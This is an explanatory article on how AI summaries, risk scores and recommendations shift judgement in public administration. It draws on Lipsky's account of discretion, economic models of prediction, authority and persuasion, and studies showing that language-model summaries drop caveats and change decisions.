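# How AI decision-support tools change judgement in public administration

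## How officials decide, and where a tool can enter

Decision-support tools in public administration are software that finds, summarises, scores or recommends for an official who formally makes the decision. Benefit offices, immigration services, courts and ministries all use them. Some are statistical models that grade cases. Others use language models, which are AI systems that produce text, such as a summary, in reply to written instructions. Governments usually present both as aids to people who remain in charge. The UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, for instance, plans to use AI to "augment - not replace - professional expertise" (*The NAO's AI Strategy*, 2026). Such tools may leave officials freer to judge, or they may move the judgement into the summary, the score or the instructions behind them.

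### Discretion

Rules seldom settle a case on their own, so officials have to use judgement. Discretion is the freedom that rules leave an official to choose between lawful outcomes. In the classic account, *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980) studied police officers, teachers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public directly, and asked why reformers never manage to remove their discretion. One reason he gave is that the work is too complicated to write down in advance, because no police officer could carry instructions for every hostile encounter. Another is that people want public services to be impartial but also to make allowance for special circumstances, which requires observing the person concerned. He also argued that discretion supports workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that the workers hold the key to their well-being,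 and so helps to make the welfare state legitimate in the eyes of both.

Adding rules does not reliably reduce this discretion. US welfare regulations were so long, and changed so often, that staff could follow only the basics and invoked the rest selectively. In Lipsky's best example, the rules barred doctors at veterans' hospitals from treating outpatients, except for tests before an expected admission. Doctors put patients on the pre-admission list whom they apparently had no plan to admit. When the hospitals introduced a proper outpatient programme, one of them enrolled 148 patients in five months, while its pre-admission list fell from 122 to 73. The doctors had used their discretion when they categorised patients, well before any formal decision about treatment.

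Lipsky argued more broadly that such choices, added together, are the policy the public actually gets. He also saw that heavy caseloads push officials into shortcuts, and the Russell Sage Foundation, which published the book, lists "rubberstamping" applications among the results. Any fair comparison of work with and without AI has to start from an office where officials take these shortcuts, rather than one where somebody reads every page.

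This section covers two kinds of work, casework and policy advice. Caseworkers apply existing rules to individual people or applications, and either make the decision or prepare it. The person affected can usually appeal. Policy advisers help work out what the rules should be. This takes policy judgement, which means deciding what matters, how much each consideration weighs and which risks are acceptable. A minister or board usually takes the final decision, so advisers influence it almost entirely by choosing what the minister or board reads.

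### Four stages of a decision

The engineering psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided decisions into four stages at which software can enter: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Their paper, *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), used air traffic control as its main example and gave each stage its own scale of automation. Earlier writers had mostly placed a whole system on a single scale, from a person doing everything, through a computer that acts once a person approves, to a computer that acts without consulting anyone.

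A system can therefore fully automate acquisition and analysis while leaving selection entirely to a person. The three psychologists favoured roughly this arrangement for air traffic control, with extensive automation for information, provided it was reliable, and much less for risky decisions. They also noticed that automation within a single stage can be weaker or stronger. Software that sorts or highlights leaves the raw material in view, while filtering, a stronger form, shows the operator only certain items. At the analysis stage, a strong form combines several variables into a single value.

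The four-stage model is useful for locating where a tool enters an official's work, but less useful for predicting behaviour. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, accept that models of this kind may not describe how people behave in complex systems. Casework can also return to an earlier stage, as when an official finds a contradiction in the analysis and looks for more information.

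Governments buy five kinds of tools. One is the risk score, a number or grade that estimates how likely an outcome is in a given case. Offices often set a cut-off score and treat cases above it differently from those below it.

| Kind of tool | What the official receives | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Passages or records that match a query | Acquiring information |
| Summary | A short text in place of a long one | Analysis, and acquisition too if nobody opens the source |
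| Risk score | An estimate for the case | Analysis, and selection once a cut-off steers the case |
| Recommendation | A proposed outcome | Selecting a decision |
| Draft | A letter or briefing ready to sign | Carrying out, though its reasons already presuppose an outcome |

The same kinds of tool appear in policy work. *Artificial Intelligence Use Cases* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, describes one tool that searches and summarises audit findings and another that groups public comments on proposed regulations by theme. The OECD (2025), a group of mostly rich democracies, reviewed 200 government uses of AI and found platforms that cluster public opinions in a similar way. Grouping comments is analysis, which is most of a policy adviser's job.

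### One claim, with and without tools

An invented disability benefit is payable to people who cannot walk 50 metres repeatedly on most days. One claimant has a spinal condition, and her file is 140 pages long. An assessor watched her walk 60 metres down a corridor. On page 87, a physiotherapist noted that she usually has to lie down for an hour after walking that far.

Without tools, the caseworker acquires the information by requesting the records and reading as many as time allows. Analysis means comparing the corridor evidence with the physiotherapist's note and judging which better reflects an ordinary week. The caseworker then selects one of three options, which are to award, refuse or seek more evidence. The rule doesn't specify how long someone can rest and still meet the "repeatedly" requirement, so two careful caseworkers could lawfully disagree. Carrying out the decision means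 writing a letter and, if the claim succeeds, starting a payment.

Once the office has a full set of tools, search software assembles the records. A language model summarises them, following a prompt (its written instructions) that specifies the medical evidence on how far the claimant can walk. The summary accurately states that she can walk 60 metres, with pain, but it omits the hour lying down because that concerns recovery, not distance. A risk score then puts the chance that she qualifies at 20 per cent, which is below the cut-off and sends the claim to a fast queue. Another program recommends refusal and drafts the letter. The caseworker reads the summary, finds the recommendation sensible and signs.

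Nobody prevented the caseworker from opening page 87. On paper the selection stage was as free as before.

A different prompt would have changed the caseworker's morning, even with the same model, file and signature. If the prompt had asked for any conflicting evidence, with page numbers, the caseworker would have seen the reference to the corridor and the physiotherapist's note side by side within a minute. The caseworker could then have spent the next half hour on the phone finding out what an ordinary week looks like.

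### Augmentation and automation

Writers on management usually distinguish automation, in which AI replaces people in a task, from augmentation, in which people and AI work on it together. Pevcin, Hržica and Debelak (2025) use this distinction in *Navigating the Automation–Augmentation Paradox*. The public managers they studied preferred augmentation for strategic planning, coordination and reporting, and described a continuing tension as they switched between automation and augmentation.

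This usage is less helpful for public decisions because both versions of the invented claim involve a person and a machine working together, and both end with a human signature. It is more useful to distinguish augmentation from automation by what determines the outcome. In augmentation, a tool does part of the work, but the official's own judgement determines the outcome. In automation, the tool's output determines the outcome, or the result of one stage of the work, whoever signs. Statutes define automated decisions in their own ways, so a decision can be human-made in law but automated in this sense.

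The definition suggests testing whether the decision changes when the tool's output changes but the file doesn't, and whether it stays the same when the file changes but the output doesn't. The refusal meets both conditions. The caseworker might well have paused if the summary had mentioned the hour of rest, but removing page 87 from the file would have changed nothing the caseworker did. With the second prompt, the official decides based on their own view of the evidence, and the tool only draws attention to that evidence. Nobody can observe the alternative in a single real case, so researchers have to compare many cases or many officials.

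Few people would object to software fetching records that a caseworker would otherwise spend a morning requesting. Automation becomes contentious when a stage that looks clerical involves a choice about what counts.

### How widely governments use them

The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that 35 of 36 member countries use AI somewhere in their administration. Uptake is strongest in internal processes and public services.

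US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their published inventory for 2025, up 105 per cent from 1,757 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, puts the rise at 69 per cent in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), apparently because it starts from a higher total for 2024. The entries are self-reported, and nearly 60 per cent of the uses with a stated stage of development were still pilots or not yet in service. Seventeen uses at the Social Security Administration, about half of its list, support service delivery and benefits processing. Oliverio's *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare, benefits and services* (2026) reports that some of the systems at the Department of Veterans Affairs also help to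 process benefits.

The definition of a tool's role also affects how much agencies must report in the inventory. They must give extra information about their most consequential uses. For 2024 these were tools affecting rights or safety that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. For 2025 they were "high-impact" uses, which serve as "the principal basis" for an outcome, and agencies flagged 445. Brookings found 32 uses that lost their flag between the two years, including software that sorts threats for FBI field offices. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the tool did not form the principal basis of a decision. An office could give the same reason for not flagging the summary in the invented claim.

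Official lists of AI tools miss much everyday use. In France, *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations* (Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues, 2026), a report by three state inspectorates, cites a count of more than 140 AI products in central government, with the number of projects per ministry ranging from none to 74. It also cites a survey in which 40 per cent of local authority staff used AI tools without permission. *The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations* (Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues, 2026) found civil servants across the European Union using commercial tools to draft, summarise and analyse, and switching between those and the official ones depending on which was more convenient.

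Much of this use is shallow so far. In a 2025 union survey of more than 2,000 British civil service managers, nearly two in three had used AI, but nine in ten of those described only basic administrative tasks, according to Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service*. Government Transformation's *Quarter of civil servants say AI saves them at least an hour* reports that in the government's own staff survey, 27 per cent said AI saved them at least an hour a week.

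### Two rival claims

Ministers tend to see those hours as a gain for judgement. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, said in a government press release that AI was cutting routine administration so that civil servants could concentrate on faster, more personal support "where it really counts". Cunéo and colleagues report that the legal directorate of France's economic and finance ministries halved the time it spent on document research, and that AI-assisted search helped staff of a public feedback service cut response times from 19 days to three. Lipsky's account of overloaded offices strengthens the ministers' case. If officials already skim and rubber-stamp, a tool that gets through 140 pages in seconds might let them give people the individual attention that heavy caseloads prevent. Officials have also always relied on colleagues' summaries, and few people think this ends their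 discretion.

The opposing claim is that the tools settle much of the judgement before the official begins, even when the software makes no mistakes. Choosing what goes into a summary means deciding what matters, and a reader who receives conclusions without the evidence loses sight of the doubts, which organisation theorists call uncertainty absorption. Relying on a tool also differs in scale from relying on a colleague, because a prompt or a cut-off can affect every claim in the country, whereas a caseworker's blind spot affects only their own files. Lipsky argued that the routines of front-line staff become policy. On this view, routines still become policy, but a design team or a supplier now writes them and never meets the claimant. Civil servants seem to see something in both accounts. Mikalef and colleagues describe staff who value the tools as a cognitive assistant, as well as worries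 about over-reliance and the erosion of skill.

The two camps could agree on how much time is saved and still disagree. If a directorate halves its research time, it matters whether its lawyers use the time saved to consider the hard files for longer or simply to clear more of them, and whether they would have reached the same view from the full documents.

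## What economic models say when information becomes cheap

The hope that tools will free officials to judge resembles an argument in economics. When one input to a decision becomes cheap, the inputs that complement it become more valuable, and some economists think judgement complements information in this way. Older research on organisations gives reason to doubt that hope, because whoever supplies the information also acquires some of the power to decide.

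### Prediction and judgement

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) model a person who must choose an action without knowing the state of the world, when the payoff depends on both. They drop the standard assumption that the decision-maker already knows the payoff of every action in every state. They define prediction as learning the state and judgement as working out the payoffs, which takes time and which they assume only people can do. For example, a bank's software can estimate the chance that a card payment is fraudulent, but somebody still has to work out what it costs to refuse an honest customer.

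The basic model has two states and two actions. The safe action yields S in either state. The risky action yields either R or r, where R > S > r, and the decision-maker has to think about each state to find out which. Before thinking, she puts the chance of R at v. If vR + (1 − v)r is no more than S, she chooses the safe action by default.

Suppose a caseworker can offer standard support, worth 6 to any claimant, or a specialist placement, worth 10 if it suits the claimant's condition and 0 if it doesn't. The condition is equally likely to be stable or fluctuating, and at first the caseworker thinks the placement has an even chance of suiting either kind. A perfect forecast of the condition doesn't change the decision by itself, because the placement is still worth only 5 on average, so everyone gets standard support.

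Now suppose that she has worked out the payoffs, at no cost, but has no forecast. She offers the placement only if it suits both conditions, which has a one in four chance of happening, and the average result is 7. If she also has the forecast, she offers the placement whenever it suits the claimant in front of her, and the average rises to 8. The forecast doubles the value of her judgement, from 1 to 2, which is why economists call the two inputs complements.

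Thinking takes time, however, so the result holds only when the delay is neither too long nor too short. If the delay reduces the decision's value by more than a quarter, the caseworker in this example won't think even with a forecast. If it reduces the value by less than about 6 per cent, she would often have thought about both conditions even without a forecast. Thinking still faster is then worth less to her with a forecast than without one, so prediction and judgement become substitutes. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, had already concluded that AI does not complement every kind of judgement, and that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would have improved them.

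In *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"* (2019), the economist Andrea Prat found the distinction between prediction and judgement convincing and applied it to university admissions. Software can predict applicants' grades, but a university also wants graduates who will add to its reputation and finances, and nobody knows exactly how grades relate to either. Better forecasts should therefore make its leaders think harder about what they want. Prat added that applicants adapt to whatever the algorithm rewards, so the data behind it no longer describe them.

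### When judgement can be fixed in advance

In this model, a decision can be automated only if somebody has worked out the best action for each state beforehand, so that a programmer can write it down, and the software can recognise the state when it arises. Agrawal and colleagues expect common situations to meet both conditions, since it is worth working out the answer once for a case that comes up daily. They suggest that machines may also take the least clear cases, because when nobody can tell which state has arisen, further thought does not help and software can apply a default as well as a person can. People keep the cases in between, which software can recognise but which are too rare for anyone to have worked out the answer in advance.

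They offer this division as speculation, and it fits the most uncertain public decisions badly, such as those about claimants whose files contradict themselves. A caseworker can often clear up the contradiction with a phone call, but in the model the uncertainty is fixed.

In a later paper, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) distinguish payoff judgement, which is knowing what to do in a given situation, from opportunity judgement, which is noticing that there is something worth doing. Rules written in advance usually capture only a fraction of either. Automating with such rules is worthwhile if lower costs or more consistent work make up for the lost judgement.

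Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official with a tool produces 80 units of benefit per case and spends effort equivalent to 30, for a net benefit of 50. Fixed rules that capture 70 per cent of the benefit and use only 1 unit of effort produce a net benefit of 55, so the office automates. If a better tool then cuts the official's effort to 20, the net benefit rises to 60 and the office should keep the official. The paper presents this as a paradox, in which better tools make automation less attractive. But in the argument the automated system stays the same while the tool improves, and the same technical advances usually improve both.

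The paper also predicts that people with better tools put in less effort. In one worked case, the user reduces effort by exactly enough to offset the tool's help, so the chance of success stays the same and the only gain is the effort saved.

None of this settles whose judgement becomes more valuable. The 2019 model has a single decision-maker, who could be the caseworker or the team that writes the prompt. In writing about radiology, the same economists asked whether the specialist who reads the scan is the best person to make the judgement, or whether someone later in the process should make it. In their 2025 paper, which adds teams, control tends to pass to whoever judges best as tools even out differences in technical skill, although communication costs can reverse this. A ministry could accept these arguments and still conclude that headquarters should exercise judgement instead of caseworkers.

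### Premises and lost doubts

The argument for complements requires that establishing the facts of a case can be cleanly separated from weighing them. Herbert Simon, whose *Administrative Behavior* (1947) shaped the study of organisations, gave a reason to doubt this. He treated a decision as a conclusion drawn from premises, some about facts and some about values. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) lists people's conceptions of purpose and the extent of their relevant knowledge among the limits on individual rationality in Simon's book. An organisation can therefore steer its members without giving them orders, by supplying what they know and what they take the purpose to be, and whoever supplies these premises shares in the decision.

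In the disability claim, the premise "can walk 60 metres" reflects an interpretation of the benefit rule as well as a fact, because the prompt asks only about distance. A caseworker who accepts that premise and reasons correctly from it will refuse the claim. Fact and value are even harder to separate with generative tools, which, as Agrawal and colleagues accept, supply some of both kinds of judgement.

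*Organizations* (March and Simon, 1993, first published in 1958) introduced the term "uncertainty absorption" for the loss of doubts when people pass on conclusions without the evidence. The next reader can do little to test the conclusion and must decide how far to trust its source, which gives the source influence.

Small doubts can also add up. Suppose an assessor is 80 per cent sure that the corridor walk was typical, a doctor is 80 per cent sure that the condition is stable, and a clerk is 80 per cent sure that no later record changes the picture. If these doubts are independent, the chance that all three are right is about 51 per cent. If each person reports only the conclusion, the caseworker sees no doubt at all. Every office has to leave out some doubts, since nobody can read everything. Whether AI summaries leave out more than human ones has to be tested.

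### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model how the better-informed party gains influence over decisions. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A principal can always overrule her subordinate, but if she knows little about the options and his aims are reasonably close to hers, she does better to approve his proposal than to pick blindly. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the principal keeps the formal right to decide.

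The principal learns the payoffs of all the options with probability E, at a cost g(E) that rises ever more steeply. The subordinate learns them with probability e. If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite option, worth B to her. If only the subordinate is informed, she approves his favourite, which is worth a fraction a of B on average, where a measures how far their aims agree. If neither is informed, they do nothing. Her expected payoff is

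E·B + (1 − E)·e·a·B − g(E)

and she keeps studying the options until the benefit of a little more study equals its cost, g′(E):

(1 − a·e)·B = g′(E)

The left-hand side of the principal's condition shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed or more trustworthy, so she studies less. The subordinate's condition is (1 − E)·b = h′(e), where b is what his favourite option is worth to him and h is his cost of effort. The better informed she is, the more often she will overrule him and the less reason he has to look for information. Aghion and Tirole's central trade-off is that a principal who studies more keeps control but discourages initiative.

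An official can take the place of the principal, and a tool that of the subordinate. Suppose a equals 0.8. With a human assistant who finds an answer half the time, the official's return to reading the file is 0.6B. With a tool that finds one 95 per cent of the time, it is 0.24B. Reading less is then a sensible response to a good tool and need not reflect laziness or awe of computers. If she still informs herself in one case in five, she determines 20 per cent of decisions and the tool determines 76 per cent, though she signs all of them. A heavier caseload also leads her to read less, because it leaves less time for each file.

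Software removes half of the trade-off, because a tool works just as well after officials overrule it. An office can therefore keep its officials well informed without losing initiative, and the only drawback is the time it takes them. Page references in a summary reduce that time, so in this model they move real authority back towards the official.

Even an informed official may go along with a recommendation she thinks is wrong. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, treat overrides, meaning decisions that depart from the recommendation, as a limited allowance, because housing places and managers' patience run out. A caseworker with k overrides and τ periods left should use one only if the gain today is at least

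V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

where V is the total benefit she can expect from the remaining periods. This is the value of saving the override. With two periods left and one override, it equals the average gain available in the last period. If overriding would help in half of all cases, by 10 on average, she should let any gain below 5 pass today. A low override rate is therefore poor evidence that officials agree with a tool.

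In the same model, officials save their overrides when a few rare cases promise very large gains and use them early when the gains are similar across cases. Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with homelessness services in St. Louis. They inferred a baseline rule from the records and treated departures from it as overrides. Overrides shifted towards services where places had recently opened up, as the model implies. They also peaked on Mondays and early in the fiscal year, but the researchers acknowledge that staffing and intake schedules could produce that pattern.

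### The permit example

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) examines whether someone who designs the information can influence a reader who knows the design and reasons correctly. In the paper's example, a prosecutor who wants a conviction chooses which investigation to run and must report the result honestly to a judge. The numbers in the example also work for a permit office.

An official approves a permit application if it has at least a 50 per cent chance of being safe. She knows that 300 of 1,000 applications are safe. With no further information, each has a 30 per cent chance of being safe, so she refuses them all. If a tool identified the safe applications perfectly, she would approve those 300.

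Suppose instead that the tool reports "appears compliant" for all 300 safe applications and 300 of the 700 unsafe ones, and marks the remaining 400 as non-compliant. When the official reads "appears compliant", she knows the application has exactly a 50 per cent chance of being safe (300 out of 600), so she approves it. She therefore approves 60 per cent of applications, although she knows that 70 per cent are unsafe.

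The fraction 3/7 follows from her standard. If the tool passes a share x of the unsafe applications, the chance that a passed application is safe is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

This equals 0.5 when x is 3/7. With any larger share, the chance falls below 50 per cent and she refuses everything. If she reasons correctly, the only constraint on the designer is that her beliefs must average the true 30 per cent. Here she puts the chance at 50 per cent for six applications in ten and at zero for the other four, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

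The official gains nothing from this tool because she still makes 300 mistakes, although she now approves unsafe applications where she used to refuse safe ones. The whole benefit goes to a designer who wants permits granted. She can limit the damage with a stricter standard. If she approves an application only when its chance of being safe is at least t, the share she approves can't exceed 0.3/t, which is 40 per cent when t is 75 per cent.

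The designer needs to know a lot to achieve this. Robertson extends the courtroom example to a judge who particularly dislikes convicting the innocent, and finds that the prosecutor succeeds only by knowing exactly how strong that dislike is. A permit official who privately required 51 per cent would approve nothing. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025), the judge knows how common guilt is but the prosecutor doesn't, so the prosecutor has to look for a design that works even if the true rate is unfavourable.

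### Human assistants, tools without aims, and checking

Aghion and Tirole had managers and thesis supervisors in mind, and Kamenica and Gentzkow had a prosecutor. Their models can't show that AI takes judgement away from officials who used to have it, since a clerk who prepares the file already holds some real authority. A fair test compares the tool with the assistants who would otherwise select the information. Ten assistants leave out different things, so some of their omissions offset each other, and their manager can ask any of them for an explanation. But an agency can measure a tool's error rate by running it on 1,000 files with known answers, which it could hardly do with each assistant.

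The arithmetic of the permit example also doesn't depend on motive. A tool that passed 3/7 of unsafe applications by accident would lead to the same 60 per cent approval rate, but a tool is unlikely to pass exactly that share by chance. If it passed half of the unsafe applications, a passed application would have only a 46 per cent chance of being safe, and a careful official would ignore the label. If it passed a quarter, the chance would be 63 per cent, and she would approve just under 48 per cent of applications. Procurement can still introduce an aim. A ministry that wants faster approvals might try several versions and keep the one with which officials approve most. That version would pass close to 3/7 of unsafe applications, even if nobody had set out to mislead.

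Officials can also read the file, which reveals the truth. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 and reading reduces the official's payoff by c. After "appears compliant", signing without reading has an even chance of being right, so its expected payoff is one half, while reading gives her 1 − c. She therefore reads whenever c is below one half, and the 60 per cent result no longer holds. A designer who wants her to sign without reading must make the label right with probability at least 1 − c.

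If the effort of reading a file, c, is a tenth of the value of a correct decision, the label has to be right nine times in ten, and approvals can't exceed 33 per cent. The official is now better off with the tool, because without it she would have to read every file. The label is more accurate because she could easily check it, even if she never does. Caseloads as heavy as those Lipsky described raise c and weaken this protection.

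### Predictions that data could refute

| Model | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and judgement (Agrawal and colleagues) | An accurate forecast improves decisions more when officials have time to weigh the consequences | Officials gain as much from the forecast when they have no such time |
| Uncertainty absorption (March and Simon) | Putting the doubts back into a summary changes some decisions | Officials decide the same way with and without the doubts |
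| Real authority (Aghion and Tirole) | Officials open fewer source files as a tool becomes more reliable or caseloads grow | Reading stays constant, or rises |
| Persuasion (Kamenica and Gentzkow) | Officials who know the error rates stop approving once a positive report no longer meets their standard | Approvals stay high after the share of unsafe cases passed exceeds 3/7 |
| Limited overrides (Pokharel and colleagues) | A larger allowance leads to more overrides, including some with smaller gains | Officials override no more often when the allowance grows |

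Several of these predictions can be true in the same office. Officials might open fewer files and still judge the hard ones better, so a fall in reading doesn't refute the first prediction. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to vary the tool's output while keeping the file the same, vary how long officials have to think, and check their decisions against a careful reading of the whole file.

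## What a summary leaves out and how readers respond

Every sentence in the summary of the hypothetical disability claim was true, but the caseworker never learned about the hour of rest. How often such omissions happen and how much they matter depend on how software writes summaries and how people read them.

### How a language model shortens a file

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To summarise a file, the software gives the model a prompt and the file's text. The model calculates how likely each possible next token is, given that input and what it has written so far, picks one, and repeats this until the summary is finished. It doesn't have to list and rank the facts first, although the prompt can include that instruction. The temperature setting controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one, so it can summarise the same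 file differently each time.

If a file is very long, the software may split it into sections, summarise each one and then summarise the summaries. A fact reaches the final summary only if every round keeps it. If each round keeps a caveat 80 per cent of the time, two rounds keep it 64 per cent of the time. The model also summarises page 87 without access to page 12, so it may miss a conflict between the physiotherapist's note and the corridor test.

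A model can lose information when it takes notes on a text. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) tested a model that made decisions about 12 companies from their filings. A particular disclosure influenced the decision when the model read the filing itself, but not when it worked from its own section-by-section notes. This happened even with texts short enough to fit into one section.

### True sentences that mislead

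A summary can mislead in at least five ways even if every sentence in it is true. The disability claim, with a few details added, can illustrate all five.

| What changes | In the file | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | A corridor test and a note about an hour's rest | The corridor test only |
| Order | Two findings of similar weight | The corridor test in the first line, the rest in the last |
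| Tone | "Walked 60 metres, with pain" | "Managed 60 metres despite some pain" |
| Lost caveat | "Walked 60 metres on what she called a good day" | "Walked 60 metres" |
| Merged disagreement | The assessor thinks she can repeat the walk and the physiotherapist thinks she can't | "Clinicians report some difficulty with walking" |

Checking each sentence of the summary against the file would reveal none of these problems.

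### When the summary changes the decision

A more demanding check is whether readers of the summary reach the same decision as readers of the source. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 300 management commentaries from the quarterly filings of large US companies and 297 transcripts of calls in which managers discuss their results with investors. A language model compressed each document into exactly 20 bullet points, about 4 per cent of its original length. The plain version of the prompt asked for the 20 most material facts, one per bullet.

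Two other models acted as decision-makers. After reading a document or its summary, each estimated the probability that the evidence pointed to a return on the company's shares below −5 per cent in the next quarter ("bear"), above 5 per cent ("bull") or in between ("neutral"). The researchers averaged three readings and treated the most likely label as the decision. A decision flip is a case in which the summary leads to a different decision from the source. For N documents, the flip rate is

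Flip = (1/N) · Σ I(cᵢ ≠ sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the decision from source i, cᵢ is the decision from its summary, and I equals 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. Lee and colleagues use the term information fidelity for how well a summary preserves the decision that the source supports.

They also measured how far the probabilities moved, even if the decision stayed the same:

d = ½ · Σ |Q(v) − P(v)|

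Here P(v) is the probability of label v after reading the source and Q(v) is the probability after reading the summary. Suppose the probabilities of bear, neutral and bull are 20, 30 and 50 per cent after reading the source, and 20, 45 and 35 per cent after reading the summary. The distance is 15 percentage points, and the decision changes from bull to neutral. If the probability of bull had been 80 per cent after reading the source, a shift of 15 points would not have changed the decision. Summaries of a given quality are therefore most likely to change decisions in close cases, which are also the cases where an official's discretion matters most.

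Models sometimes change their answer when they read the same text again, so the researchers measured that first. Rereading a filing flipped 7.0 per cent of decisions, compared with 31.5 per cent after reading a plain summary. The average distance rose from 5.0 to 15.3 points. For the call transcripts, the flip rate was 5.7 per cent on rereading and 24.9 per cent after a summary.

To find out what the summaries left out, the researchers used a model to split each document into single facts and label each as headline, context or boilerplate. Context meant caveats, comparisons and other facts that change how a headline should be read. It made up 25 per cent of the facts in the filings but only 9 per cent of those in the summaries. The transcripts lost less context because they were shorter and more of their facts fitted into 20 bullets.

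To test whether the missing context mattered, the researchers then added it back to the summaries that had flipped a decision and had the model decide again. For the filings, this restored the original decision in 37 per cent of cases. Adding the same number of boilerplate or random facts restored it in 16 to 19 per cent, so about half of the recovery came from the context itself. For the transcripts, adding the context restored the original decision in 33 per cent of cases, and adding boilerplate or random facts did so in 19 to 27 per cent.

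Most of the decisions that flipped stayed flipped when the caveats were restored, so lost context can't be the whole explanation. Decisions also depended on which model wrote the summary. In a comparison of four models, any two led to the same decision on only about three-quarters of the documents, and some tended to make companies look better and others worse. A benefit office that switched supplier might therefore change some of its decisions even if its rules stayed the same.

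This study tested models making decisions from financial texts, so its percentages can't be applied directly to caseworkers reading medical files. A flip also may not be an error, because the test measures only whether the summary led to the same decision as the full text, not whether that decision was right. When Lee and colleagues put their best summaries into a commercial share-forecasting product, the forecasts tracked actual returns 8.3 per cent better than forecasts from the full documents. A forecaster can check a forecast against the share price, but a caseworker who refuses a claim may never find out whether the claimant qualified, so agreement with a careful reading of the file may be the best standard a benefit office has.

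### Better prompts and rival summaries

Lee and colleagues then rewrote the prompt to tell the model to keep the comparison or caveat that gave each figure its meaning. With the same number of bullets, flips fell from 31.5 to 21.2 per cent for the filings, but only from 24.9 to 22.1 per cent for the transcripts, which could be due to chance. In a smaller test of longer summaries, with up to 40 bullets, the probabilities moved less, but flips remained well above the rereading rate.

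The improved prompt has a drawback for public decisions. It specified the decision a reader would make from the summary and included an instruction to preserve "the source's dominant signal", which requires the model to work out which way the evidence points. In the disability claim, a similar prompt would have the software judge whether the file supports an award and then write a summary that leads the caseworker to the same conclusion. The caseworker would more often reach the decision the full file supports, but the software would have done more of the judging. Asking for conflicting evidence with page numbers avoids this because the model doesn't have to judge the outcome.

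The researchers also tried using two models. Merging their plain summaries gave a flip rate of 25.6 per cent for the filings, which was better than one plain summary but worse than one summary with the improved prompt. In a more elaborate method, both models used the improved prompt, and a software agent searched the source wherever their summaries differed, then chose the summary that overstated less. The researchers did not let the agent edit the summaries, because its edits in early trials tended to make them less faithful.

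In one case, the two summaries covered a call by the defence company Lockheed Martin. One presented the Golden Dome missile-defence programme as a main source of new growth, while the other kept the managers' warning that they could not yet put a number on it. The first summary led to a "bull" decision. The agent chose the second, which led to a neutral decision, as did the full transcript. Across all the documents, this method reduced flips to 19.5 per cent for filings and 19.9 per cent for transcripts, which was not significantly better than the improved prompt alone. The rate for filings was still almost three times the rereading rate.

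### Tone, framing and lost caution

Other researchers have measured how summaries change a text, but not how those changes affect decisions. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had models summarise product reviews and news interviews, and used another model to label each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the source's in 26.42 per cent of cases. In 10.12 per cent of cases, the summary was clearly closer in content to the first third of the source than to the middle.

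Most of the changes in tone were mild. In an earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), fewer than one in a hundred summaries of news interviews turned a positive text negative or the reverse, and most changes were between neutral and negative. A peer reviewer objected that many texts mix praise with criticism, so a single label can't describe them well. The area chair who oversaw the reviews questioned the assumption that every part of an interview matters equally, since summarising would then be pointless. If some parts matter more than others, favouring the opening is a fault only when the opening deserves less space than it gets.

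The models tested were small or old, and all are well behind the best now on sale. The earlier version of the paper used GPT-3.5 Turbo and three models small enough to run on a good laptop. In reply to the reviewers, Alessa and colleagues added two newer models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 4B, which did no better. These two changed the label in 26.5 to 45.9 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the type of text.

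Framing is harder to detect than tone because it lies in what a text emphasises. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2026) gives the example of a BBC story about a study of meat in South Africa. The human-written summary reported that shops had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. One AI system's summary described a growing scandal over meat products. Both summaries fit the facts, but the second also conveys how readers should feel about them.

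Pastorino and Moosavi examined 15,499 one-sentence summaries from 27 systems. Three language models voted on whether each summary imposed an angle of this kind, and the researchers corrected the totals using 320 summaries that an expert had labelled. Larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude, often imposed an angle more frequently than people did. Smaller systems imposed one less frequently, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey any angle. The models tested are older ones, and a single sentence has to leave out more than a one-page briefing does.

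Policy advisers have more reason to worry about overgeneralised summaries of research. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked whether summaries dropped quantities, so that "75 per cent of patients" became "patients"; changed results from the past tense to the present, so that a finding about one sample sounded like a general truth; or turned findings into recommendations. Ten models produced 4,300 summaries of scientific abstracts, and the odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the summaries as in the abstracts.

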